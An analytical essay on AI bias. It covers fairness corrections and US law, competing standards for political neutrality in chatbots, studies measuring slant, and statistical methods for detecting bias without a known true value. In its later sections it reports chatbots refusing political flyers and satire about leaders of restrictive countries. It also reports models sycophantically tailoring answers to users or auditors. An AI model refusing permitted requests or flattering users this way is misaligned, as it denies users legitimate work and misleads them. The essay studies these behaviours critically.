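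The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. An employer that uses such a tool must tell applicants in advance. If it turns someone down, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. That person must have the authority to overrule the decision and must not simply defer to the tool. Developers must tell their customers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it is known to go wrong.

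None of these duties requires anyone to change a model's output. The FTC objects to the liability created by the replacement, which applies the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the FTC thinks this puts "pressure" on developers to "alter" outputs. That may be true, but it's a weaker claim than saying the law requires false results. Fines for late trains may likewise tempt a railway to falsify its records without requiring it to.

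Kevin Moriarty (2026) also argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the two laws don't conflict, because a company could have obeyed even the original Colorado law and avoided deceiving anyone by disclosing that it was doing so.

### The two arguments

The FTC's argument, as it applies to fairness corrections, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate output that their systems can reasonably produce.
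2. Customers rely on this when they use the systems.
3. A developer who adjusts a system to avoid unequal results for different groups makes it less accurate than customers expect.
4. Customers who don't know about the adjustment have a false belief about something that matters to them.
5. Causing such a belief is illegal deception, and obeying a state law is no excuse.
6. So a developer who makes undisclosed fairness adjustments may be breaking federal law.

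The attorneys general argue this way:

1. Developers shape a model's output by choosing its data, training it and giving it instructions, and each of these can introduce biases.
2. So a model's output isn't neutral before anyone corrects it.
3. Correcting it to prevent unlawful discrimination doesn't make it less accurate.
4. Customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law.
5. So a developer who makes such corrections isn't deceiving anyone.

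The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The attorneys general accept that consumers value accuracy and that companies should answer for their promises. Bilal Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises other parts of the proposal but agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system's aims differ materially from what they would expect. The main disagreement is over the third premise in each list, and the two premises can't both be true of the same correction.

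### Is uncorrected output the truthful baseline?

The order's phrase "truthful outputs" is ambiguous. If it means outputs that are true, a law requiring companies to change them would require falsehoods. But if it means whatever a model would have produced without a fairness correction, the order assumes that the uncorrected output was true.

That assumption often fails. The American health program that predicted patients' costs underestimated how ill Black patients were, and nobody had corrected it for fairness. The image generator that drew women in 95 of 100 pictures of nurses exaggerated women's share of the nursing workforce before anyone adjusted it. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) notes that chatbots tend to drift towards telling users what they want to hear, so developers may have to steer a model to keep it accurate.

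A chatbot may not have an uncorrected version to use as a baseline. Before training on people's ratings of its answers, a language model just continues the text it receives, and it may respond to a question with more questions. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues in its comment to the FTC that no stage of building a model is purely factual or free of choices.

The attorneys general are therefore right that models aren't neutral to begin with, but this doesn't show that correcting them helps. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too heavy becomes accurate if its owner subtracts 2 kg from every reading. If he subtracts 5 kg, it reads 3 kg too light, which is worse than before. He can tell whether the correction helped only by comparing the corrected reading with the person's true weight, because comparing it with the old reading just shows how much he subtracted.

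The FTC also treats errors differently depending on their cause. It doesn't regard a model's ordinary false statements, known as hallucinations, as deceptive in themselves, because they result from technical limits rather than a decision to pursue some other aim. Suppose one image generator draws 95 women per 100 nurses because of limits in its training, and another draws 81 because its developer secretly tried to make the pictures more equal and went too far. Both miss the share of women among American nurses by about seven points, but only the second developer would have to worry about the FTC. The distinction makes sense if the offence is misleading customers about a product's aims, though the first generator is no more accurate than the second. The attorneys general add that hallucinations may also become a design choice once developers know how to prevent them.

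### Does a fairness correction cost accuracy?

Developers modify outputs to obey the law or prevent harm, and the attorneys general go too far when they write that "none of these modifications reduce the 'accuracy' of the models". A modification with a good purpose can still produce false outputs, as Gemini's did. They can defend only the weaker claim that a fairness correction *need not* reduce accuracy.

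Jean-Philippe Beaudet, writing for an industry group, the Digital Chamber, gives the example of tuning face-recognition systems so that they work on both black and white faces. Suppose 90% of the faces that a system has to identify belong to a larger group and 10% to a smaller one. With these invented figures, the developer could improve the results for the smaller group in either of two ways:

| Version | Correct for the larger group | Correct for the smaller group | Correct overall |
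|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 80% | 97.1% |
| Trained on more photos of the smaller group | 99% | 95% | 98.6% |
| Same photos, with the smaller group's errors counted more heavily | 97% | 90% | 96.3% |

The new photos make the system fairer and more accurate. Counting the smaller group's errors more heavily cuts that group's error rate from 20% to 10%, but the system makes more mistakes overall. Some people would still prefer that version to the original, though a customer who had paid for the highest overall accuracy would have reason to complain.

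If a model already makes the most accurate predictions possible from its information, changing them can't make them more accurate by the same measure, and usually makes them less so. Fairness corrections can improve accuracy only because real models are less accurate than they could be, often for groups that are rare in their data. The FTC's third premise and the attorneys general's are therefore each true of some corrections and false of others.

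Disclosing a correction doesn't settle whether it is a bias. If Google had warned above every picture that Gemini varied people's ethnicity regardless of history, it would have deceived nobody, but the pictures of soldiers would have been just as wrong. A developer could also correct a face-recognition system for fairness by training it on more photos of the smaller group, and customers who were never told would still get a better product than they expected.

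### Correcting a prediction and changing a decision

Much of the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears if developers leave accurate predictions alone and people change how they use them. Suppose a college uses a program to predict each applicant's chance of passing first-year mathematics, and admits those with at least a 70% chance. The program accurately predicts a 60% chance for applicants from schools that don't teach advanced mathematics. The college thinks it's unfair to reject them because their schools didn't offer the subject.

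The program's developer could report their chance as 75%. The college would then admit them and expect 25 in every 100 to fail, but 40 would. It would also see no reason to offer them extra teaching, because the false figure would hide the need for it. Alternatively, the program could go on reporting 60%, and the college could admit the same applicants anyway, knowing their real chance of passing, and give them a summer course.

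The second policy could still be unfair. It would reject an applicant from a better-equipped school who had a 65% chance of passing while admitting others with a 60% chance, and the rejected applicant might call that a bias. But this complaint is about which norm admissions should follow, not about truth, so the executive order's concern about false results doesn't apply to it.

In a case the attorneys general cite, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected job applicants above a certain age. The whole problem was the decision to reject them, so removing the age limit doesn't require anyone to misstate how well older people teach.

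Colorado's replacement law makes a similar distinction. People can ask for a decision to be reconsidered and can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but they can't have "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" corrected. An applicant can have a wrongly recorded criminal conviction removed, but one who thinks a score is too low has to ask a person to reconsider the decision. The FTC could reply that developers might still adjust the scores in advance to avoid being sued. That would be a good reason to check whether the scores are accurate, which the law's rules on notice and review don't guarantee.

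The line between predictions and decisions is less clear when a system gives advice. If an employer asks a program to rank applicants by how much they are likely to sell, and the developer has secretly moved some applicants up to even out the groups' rankings, the ranking is false. If the employer instead asks whom to interview, the answer is a recommendation, which can't be false in the same way. But it can still rest on a false prediction, or on an aim the employer doesn't share and wasn't told about.

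## What would make a chatbot politically unbiased?

An employer who asks a program whom to interview usually has an aim, such as higher sales, and can complain if the program serves a different one. Someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty may only want a fair answer, but people disagree about what counts as fair and use at least four reference standards to judge it.

Under an equal-space standard, an answer is neutral if it gives each side of a dispute the same amount of space. Under a public-opinion standard, it is neutral if it takes roughly the average person's position. Under an evidence standard, it is neutral if it agrees with the evidence, regardless of which party that favors. Under a mirrored-request standard, which applies to pairs of requests rather than single answers, a chatbot is neutral if it treats a request from one side the same way it treats the matching request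 from the other.

Suppose 60% of the public would answer yes to the factual question "Is human activity the main cause of recent global warming?" and 60% would answer yes to the value question "Should murderers face the death penalty?"

| Standard | Global warming | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | As many words for the doubters as for the climate scientists | As many words for it as against it |
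| Public opinion | A hesitant yes | A hesitant yes |
| Evidence | Yes | Findings on deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, but no verdict |
| Mirrored requests | Equal help with a speech arguing yes and a speech arguing no | The same |

The equal-space standard works badly for global warming, because giving the doubters half the answer would suggest that climate scientists are evenly split. The evidence standard works well there but can't settle whether the death penalty is right. Even if researchers knew exactly how many murders each execution prevents, someone who thinks the state should never kill a prisoner could accept the figure and still object.

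The public-opinion standard treats the cause of global warming and the death penalty as the same kind of question, although public opinion doesn't determine what is warming the planet. The standard is also ambiguous. If 60% of people favour the death penalty, a chatbot could argue for it every time, or it could argue for it in 60% of conversations and against it in the other 40%. The second approach would match the public exactly, but two people who asked the same question could get opposite advice.

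A chatbot can meet the mirrored-request standard and still mislead people. If it told every conservative that the death penalty deters murder and every liberal that it doesn't, it would treat both sides alike but give one of them a false answer.

Some researchers have used public opinion as their standard. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a test that compares nine models' answers to nearly 1,500 survey questions with the answers of the US public and at least 60 groups within it. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a "concerning misalignment of values". This finding is concerning only if a chatbot ought to share the average American's values, which users in Brazil or India might dispute.

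A questionnaire may also fail to measure a stable opinion. Standard questionnaires typically place leading models on the left, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the results partly reflect sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to whoever seems to be asking. If a model assumes that a left-leaning academic wrote a political questionnaire and answers to suit that person, its score partly reflects that assumption.

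### Letting readers judge

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to judge the slant of pairs of answers without naming the models. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments and perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Readers rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

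Many Democrats, as well as Republicans, perceived a left-wing slant in the answers. This makes it much less likely that the perception arose only because Republicans judged the answers by their own norms, as Kelly's account predicts they would.

Readers can agree about whether an answer is slanted and still be wrong. If most of them rejected the evidence on global warming, they would see a slant in an accurate answer. Westwood and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing topics that mostly depend on trade-offs between values, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle disputed facts.

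The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The models then expressed more ambivalence, readers perceived less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. Hall later said that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position, and that they liked a model to describe all the arguments. The researchers had let readers decide what counted as slanted, and the readers seem to have used a standard close to equal space.

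### Counting the sides

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused the questions for The Washington Post. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also put every question to every model five times and had another AI model classify those answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance of left and right stayed fairly stable.

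The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%.

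Models with a conservative reputation leaned left too. Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. The social media site Gab advertises its model, Arya, as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab is unlikely to have wanted this, so a model's left-wing slant doesn't prove that its developer is left-wing.

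The Post's test uses a loose version of the equal-space standard, since it checks whether each side appears, not how much space it gets. An answer with 25 words for the death penalty and five against would count as giving both sides. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more space for context. The objection to the 43% is fair, but Gemini usually gave both sides within the same limit. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't replicate Gemini's few one-sided answers.

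Gemini was also the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. This improved its score on the test, though many people would think worse of a chatbot that treated a war of conquest as an open question. Some one-sided answers would also fail other standards. For example, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls that Schaul cites.

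### The companies' own tests

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company lists five kinds of biased behaviour:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing political questions without a good reason

Its test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. In the most heated liberal version of the immigration question, for example, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". In the most heated conservative version, the user says that the country is "being invaded". Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30%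 lower than their predecessors. Heated liberal prompts led to more biased answers than heated conservative ones did.

OpenAI mostly applies the mirrored-request standard, because it wants a model's reasoning and coverage to stay the same however the user slants the question. It also wants equal space given to each view on topics with several "legitimate" viewpoints, but someone has to decide which are legitimate, and for global warming that means consulting the evidence. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, points out that OpenAI never defines bias. OpenAI's list does make clear what the company is trying to prevent. More oddly, the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero for bias.

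OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses are about other subjects, such as recipes or code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses did, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.01/5.75 = 0.17% of the political ones, or about one in 575. That rate is still low, but it is about 17 times the rate for all responses.

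Anthropic's test comes closest to a pure mirrored-request standard. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and a matching one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

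| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, which eases the concern that Sonnet was grading itself along with its competitors. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Sonnet disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. So two graders with the same written instructions can apply different ideas of equal treatment.

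Anthropic separately counted how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35% of its answers, although it scored 94% for even-handedness, so the same set of answers can score very differently on the two standards. The lower score isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay doesn't want half of it to argue the other side.

Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the gain to the model treating users more evenly when they ask for a funny story arguing a political position or ask to be convinced of one. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for its three 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated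 news site The Stochastic Parrot.

Scores this high are compatible with what the Post found. A chatbot could write equally good speeches for and against the death penalty when users ask for them, and still argue against it when someone asks whether it is right. That chatbot would mostly score well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. Anthropic's test is more relevant to users who want help making a case, while the Post's is closer to what someone who hasn't made up their mind would experience.

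### Do truthful models lean left?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to be truthful also makes it politically neutral, as supporters of the evidence standard might hope. They used reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well.

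Fulay and colleagues began with three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. This might only have reflected the raters' tastes, so the researchers trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts: school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw false answers, and very simple facts written by other AI models. They trained models of three sizes on each collection, making 12 combinations.

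Then they had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

The political content that Fulay and colleagues found in the collections of facts can't have caused the lean, because they removed it before training. It made up about 2% of the tempting questions and less than 1% of the other collections.

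Another possible explanation is that the models had learned to respond to writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both happened to use "not" more often, a model might give both lower scores. To check, the researchers trained a much simpler program that uses only runs of up to three words. Its lean was similar to the full models' for the simple AI-written facts but not for the other three collections. Style therefore seems a poor explanation for most of the result, although a large model could pick up features of style that three-word runs don't capture.

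A third explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often true. This may account for some of the lean on climate change, where the American parties dispute facts as well as policies. It is less convincing for labour unions, because whether unions deserve more power depends heavily on values. Yet the truth-trained models leaned furthest left on that topic, scoring left-leaning statements about 0.23 points higher on their scale. On the death penalty, the same models scored right-leaning statements about 0.15 points higher, but few people would conclude that executions are scientifically justified.

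The political statements could also be responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and if it made the left-leaning ones sound more like a textbook, a model trained on textbook facts would score them higher. Fulay and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to match the statements' style and length and then audited them, but they still list GPT-3.5's possible biases as a limitation. A good check would be to have conservatives and liberals each write their own side's statements.

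The experiment shows that a model trained only for truth, on material with almost no politics in it, can still end up with a political slant that its developers didn't intend and can't yet explain, but this doesn't mean that truth has a political side.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The US government now requires both truth and neutrality from the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sets two requirements for models bought by federal agencies. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In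 a memorandum that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts.

Truth-seeking is a version of the evidence standard. Ideological neutrality could be any of the other three, and whether one answer can satisfy both requirements depends on which. Suppose a user asks whether humans are causing global warming. If neutrality means equal space, no answer can satisfy both requirements, because a truthful one has to favour one side. The same is true if neutrality means that readers perceive no slant, since people who reject the science will perceive one. But if neutrality means only that the developer hasn't added partisan values, a plain yes satisfies both.

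On the death penalty, the requirements are compatible, but neither is enough alone. Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and an executed murderer can't kill again. A chatbot that only ever mentioned the first fact would say nothing false, but its answers would clearly lean one way. An answer with both facts could satisfy both requirements, but there are many more facts that a complete answer could include, and someone would have to decide which mattered most.

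The word "intentionally" also limits the neutrality requirement. If a model leaned left only because of truthfulness training, as in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, its developer would not have built in that lean intentionally. The order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, refers to a slant in only one direction, and Schaul reports that some Democrats fear the order could tilt AI to the right. Hall complains in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration's mandate so far gives no instructions for defining ideological bias, measuring it or keeping the policy from turning into state censorship.

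### A slant that isn't left or right

All the tests so far concentrate on American politics, so they could miss a slant that favours neither American party. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports such a slant. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about the governments and leaders of ten countries. According to the Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*, five of the countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or don't enforce them.

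The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but did not apply it to Trump or Charles.

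The models treated these requests differently, although only the country changed. A flyer that is harmless in London can put someone in prison in Bangkok. That risk would justify warning a user in Thailand, but it is a poor reason to refuse a user in Australia, where the Board sent its requests from. It is a better justification for another of the Board's findings, that models which gave an opinion were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. These models often cited the danger to protesters, which is real.

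The Board couldn't determine why the models behaved this way. Developers may have imposed restrictions deliberately, or the models may have learned them from their training data. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), Clay Calvert contrasts the finding with the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, which concerns distortions that companies introduce on purpose.

A May 2026 study in Nature supports the explanation based on training data. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said China isn't generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but the Chinese state already controls the environment that Chinese-language text comes from.

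Matching public opinion would not fix this. In a country that jails people for criticising its ruler, few people will tell a pollster that they oppose him. A chatbot that matched the poll would repeat the opinions people felt safe expressing, and a user could not tell whether people actually held them.

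## Can bias be defined or detected without a reference standard?

In a country that jails its ruler's critics, an opinion poll probably overstates his support, though nobody knows by how much. So people can have good reason to call a result biased without knowing the correct answer. But they still have a reference standard in mind, which is what respondents would say if they felt safe.

Using a standard to find bias doesn't always require knowing the correct answer. Researchers have several ways of finding bias when nobody knows that answer. Each method assumes some standard, though it may not appear to, and can mislead if the assumption is false.

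### What an output can reveal by itself

Leaving random error aside, an estimate is the sum of two things:

output = true value + bias

If a bathroom scale reads 72 kg, the person could weigh 70 kg on a scale that reads 2 kg too heavy, or 75 kg on one that reads 3 kg too light. Weighing the same person a thousand times would only give a more exact figure for the sum of the person's weight and the scale's bias. Statisticians say the bias is not "identified", meaning that different values of it, paired with different true weights, would produce the same data.

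Comparing two groups doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting one group's average output from the other's gives

gap in outputs = gap in true values + difference in bias

Say a program marks essays from two schools and gives North an average of 64 and South an average of 58. Every row of this table describes a case that would produce those averages.

| North's true average | South's true average | Bias for North | Bias for South | What the program is doing |
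|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 58 | 0 | 0 | Marking both schools correctly |
| 61 | 61 | +3 | −3 | Favouring North |
| 70 | 54 | −6 | +4 | Favouring South |
| 59 | 53 | +5 | +5 | Marking both schools too generously |

We can infer a difference in bias from the six-point gap only if we know or assume the true gap. Someone who assumes the schools are equally good will see a six-point bias towards North, while someone who assumes North is 16 points better will see a ten-point bias towards South. Even someone who knew the true gap couldn't detect the bias in the last row, because it is the same for both schools and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

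A picture of a nurse has no true value, so the equation for bias has to use what the picture ought to show instead. If a true value exists but nobody knows it, the bias is unknown. Without any standard, bias is undefined because there is nothing to subtract from the output.

The functional account of bias is a partial exception, because under it, every image generator is biased, whatever mix of nurses it draws. So the account can't, by itself, support a complaint about any particular generator.

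### Changing only the name

An invariance test can detect a difference in bias without a known true value, because the true value cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Suppose a hiring program scores a CV at 0.70 under one name and 0.62 under another. If the CV should get the same score under either name, the true values are equal, and the whole 0.08 gap is a difference in bias.

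The test doesn't show which score is right. If the CV deserves 0.70, the program undervalues the second applicant. If it deserves 0.62, the program overvalues the first, and if it deserves 0.90, the program undervalues both. Knowing that the scores differ is often enough, though. Karvonen and Marks, for example, measured gaps of up to 12 percentage points in their hiring experiment without deciding who deserved an interview.

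But the test assumes that the name should make no difference, which is one of Kelly's symmetry standards. An employer might reply that, among people with identical CVs, those with the first name perform slightly better than those with the second. One could answer with figures showing that they don't, which appeals to a descriptive standard. Or one could say that employers ought to ignore names even if names do predict performance, which appeals to an ideal standard.

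For other features the assumption is false. If someone asks a medical chatbot for a drug dose and changes the patient's age from 30 to 80, the dose should often change, because older kidneys clear many drugs more slowly. A chatbot that gave the same dose would pass the invariance test but might harm the older patient.

An invariance test also misses any bias that affects both versions equally. If the hiring program undervalues degrees from evening colleges, it will mark down both copies of a CV that lists one. A tester could change the college instead of the name, but it is much less obvious that an employer should ignore where somebody studied.

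### Comparing models with one another

Three thermometers in the same room read 21, 21 and 24 degrees. Even without knowing the temperature, we can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The third may be faulty, or the room may be at 24 degrees and the first two may come from the same bad batch. The room may also be at 18 degrees, in which case all three read too high.

The reason is the same as for the two schools. Each reading is the sum of the temperature, any bias that all three thermometers share, and that thermometer's own bias. Subtracting one reading from another removes the temperature and the shared bias, leaving only the difference between those two thermometers' own biases.

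Trusting the majority makes sense if the instruments err independently, since two thermometers with unrelated faults would rarely give the same wrong reading. Language models are not independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. A comparison can also single out the wrong model. In The Washington Post's test of political answers, Gemini stood out because it nearly always gave both sides, so someone looking only for the outlier might have suspected it of bias.

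Disagreement between systems is also weaker evidence of bias when there is no single correct answer. If two thermometers in the same room disagree, at least one is wrong, but two image generators may both be acceptable even if they draw different numbers of male nurses.

### Matching people on their total score

Psychologists who write tests face a similar problem when they look for questions that are unfair to some group, because they have no direct measure of anyone's ability. They often match people by total score and then compare the groups on each question. For example, among pupils who got 12 words right on a 20-word vocabulary test, 70% of those from the city might know "escalator", compared with 45% of those from the countryside with the same score. The question would then seem to measure where pupils live as well as how many words they know.

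This method can find one or two bad questions, but it cannot show that the whole test is biased against rural pupils. Everyone in the comparison got 12 of the 20 words right, so the percentages of pupils who got each word right add up to 1,200 in both groups. The gaps between the groups therefore add up to zero. If city pupils are 25 points ahead on "escalator", rural pupils must be 25 points ahead on the other 19 words combined.

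Suppose some pupils take a general-knowledge test in their second language and lose a quarter of their marks because of it. A pupil who would have got 16 questions right gets 12, so the psychologist compares her with native speakers who got 12. If the language makes every question harder by about the same amount, the two groups will score about the same on each one, and the psychologist will find no bias.

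An auditor could use this method on a program that scores job applicants for ten skills. It would reveal the bias if the program marked women down for leadership alone. If the program marked them down equally for all ten skills, the auditor would match women with less able men and see no gap. The method uses the total score as its reference standard, so it can't detect bias in that score.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

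Doctors often have to judge a new test for a disease when the existing test is imperfect too. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that it is sometimes possible to estimate how often each test is wrong without knowing who is ill. They used a latent-class method, which treats whether each patient is ill as a hidden ("latent") category.

It works for other yes-or-no judgements as well. Say two programs, A and B, flag abusive posts on two forums, and nobody has checked which posts are really abusive. Here are the results per 1,000 posts:

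| | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs flag the post | 370 | 90 |
| Only A flags it | 180 | 180 |
| Only B flags it | 80 | 80 |
| Neither flags it | 370 | 650 |

Let p and q be the unknown shares of abusive posts on the first and second forums. Let J_A be A's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and J_B the same for B. A flags 55% of posts on the first forum and 27% on the second. If it is equally accurate on both, only the difference in abuse can explain this, so

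(p − q) × J_A = 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28

B flags 45% and 17%, so (p − q) × J_B is also 0.28.

The next step uses how often the programs agree. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75% of posts on the first forum. In fact both flag 37%, which is 12.25 points more. If the programs make their mistakes independently, this excess arises only because both respond to abuse, and it equals p(1 − p) × J_A × J_B. On the second forum the excess is 0.09 − 0.27 × 0.17 = 0.0441. Dividing both figures by 0.28 × 0.28 removes J_A and J_B:

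p(1 − p)/(p − q)² = 1.5625

q(1 − q)/(p − q)² = 0.5625

Subtracting the second equation from the first and simplifying gives 1 − p − q = p − q, so p = 0.5. Putting this into the first equation gives (p − q)² = 0.16, so q is either 0.1 or 0.9. If q is 0.1, J_A is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7, and A flags 90% of abusive posts and 20% of harmless ones. B flags 80% and 10%. (Hui and Walter use a more general technique, maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most probable.)

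Learning this much from a table of unlabelled posts depends on several assumptions. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists two: each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the tests' errors are independent given whether the condition is present. The populations must also differ in how common the condition is. Finally, we have to assume that the programs do better than chance, because q = 0.9 fits the table equally well. If q were 0.9, both programs would flag harmless posts more often than abusive ones.

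Assuming equal accuracy is especially awkward in research on bias. If the two forums serve different ethnic groups, the researcher may be trying to find out whether the programs are equally accurate for both groups. Using three programs removes the need for this assumption. Within one group, they give seven independent figures, enough to estimate three true positive rates, three false positive rates and the share of abusive posts. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* gives a similar "Rule of Three" for using one test repeatedly, which requires at least three observations per individual.

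Adding programs doesn't remove the need for independent errors, though. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and warns that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. If a program were compared with a copy of itself, for example, the two would always agree, and the calculation would give both a perfect record. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*, suggest that the approach may be more useful for measuring agreement than accuracy.

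A less extreme version of this could easily happen with real programs. If both programs learned from the same human ratings, and the raters often mistook one group's dialect for abuse, both would wrongly flag many of the same posts. The calculation would count much of this agreement as evidence that the posts were abusive.

### Baselines from UN votes

Choi and colleagues tried to give each test an explicit baseline, including tests of opinions with no obvious correct answer. They studied how language models portray the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US), each of which can veto a resolution. They used 722 official Council records and ran five tests on four models.

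| Test | What the model does | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Picks the more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" of two members | A ranking based on votes |
| Keywords | Ranks the five members by their contribution to an issue, or from the worst actor | A ranking based on votes |
| Voting | Votes on a failed draft in the role of one member | That member's real vote |
| Vetoes | Says who vetoed a resolution that in fact passed | No vetoes for anyone |
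| Headlines | Writes neutral headlines about a failed draft | Equally similar to headlines showing a member in support and in opposition |

The real votes are a good standard for the voting test. The pairs and keywords tests have no such standard, since there is no official record of who was uncooperative. Choi and colleagues built what they call a "pseudo" unbiased ranking from votes on failed drafts, rather than ask experts, who often disagree.

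A vote for a draft scores 0.5, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1. They then adjust for s, the share of drafts on the subject that the member helped to propose. They multiply the score for a yes by 1 − s, because voting for one's own proposals is partly self-interested, and the score for a no by s, because they see opposition as more telling from a member that is active on the subject. (They also set a small minimum for both multipliers, and used a language model to judge which subjects each draft concerned.)

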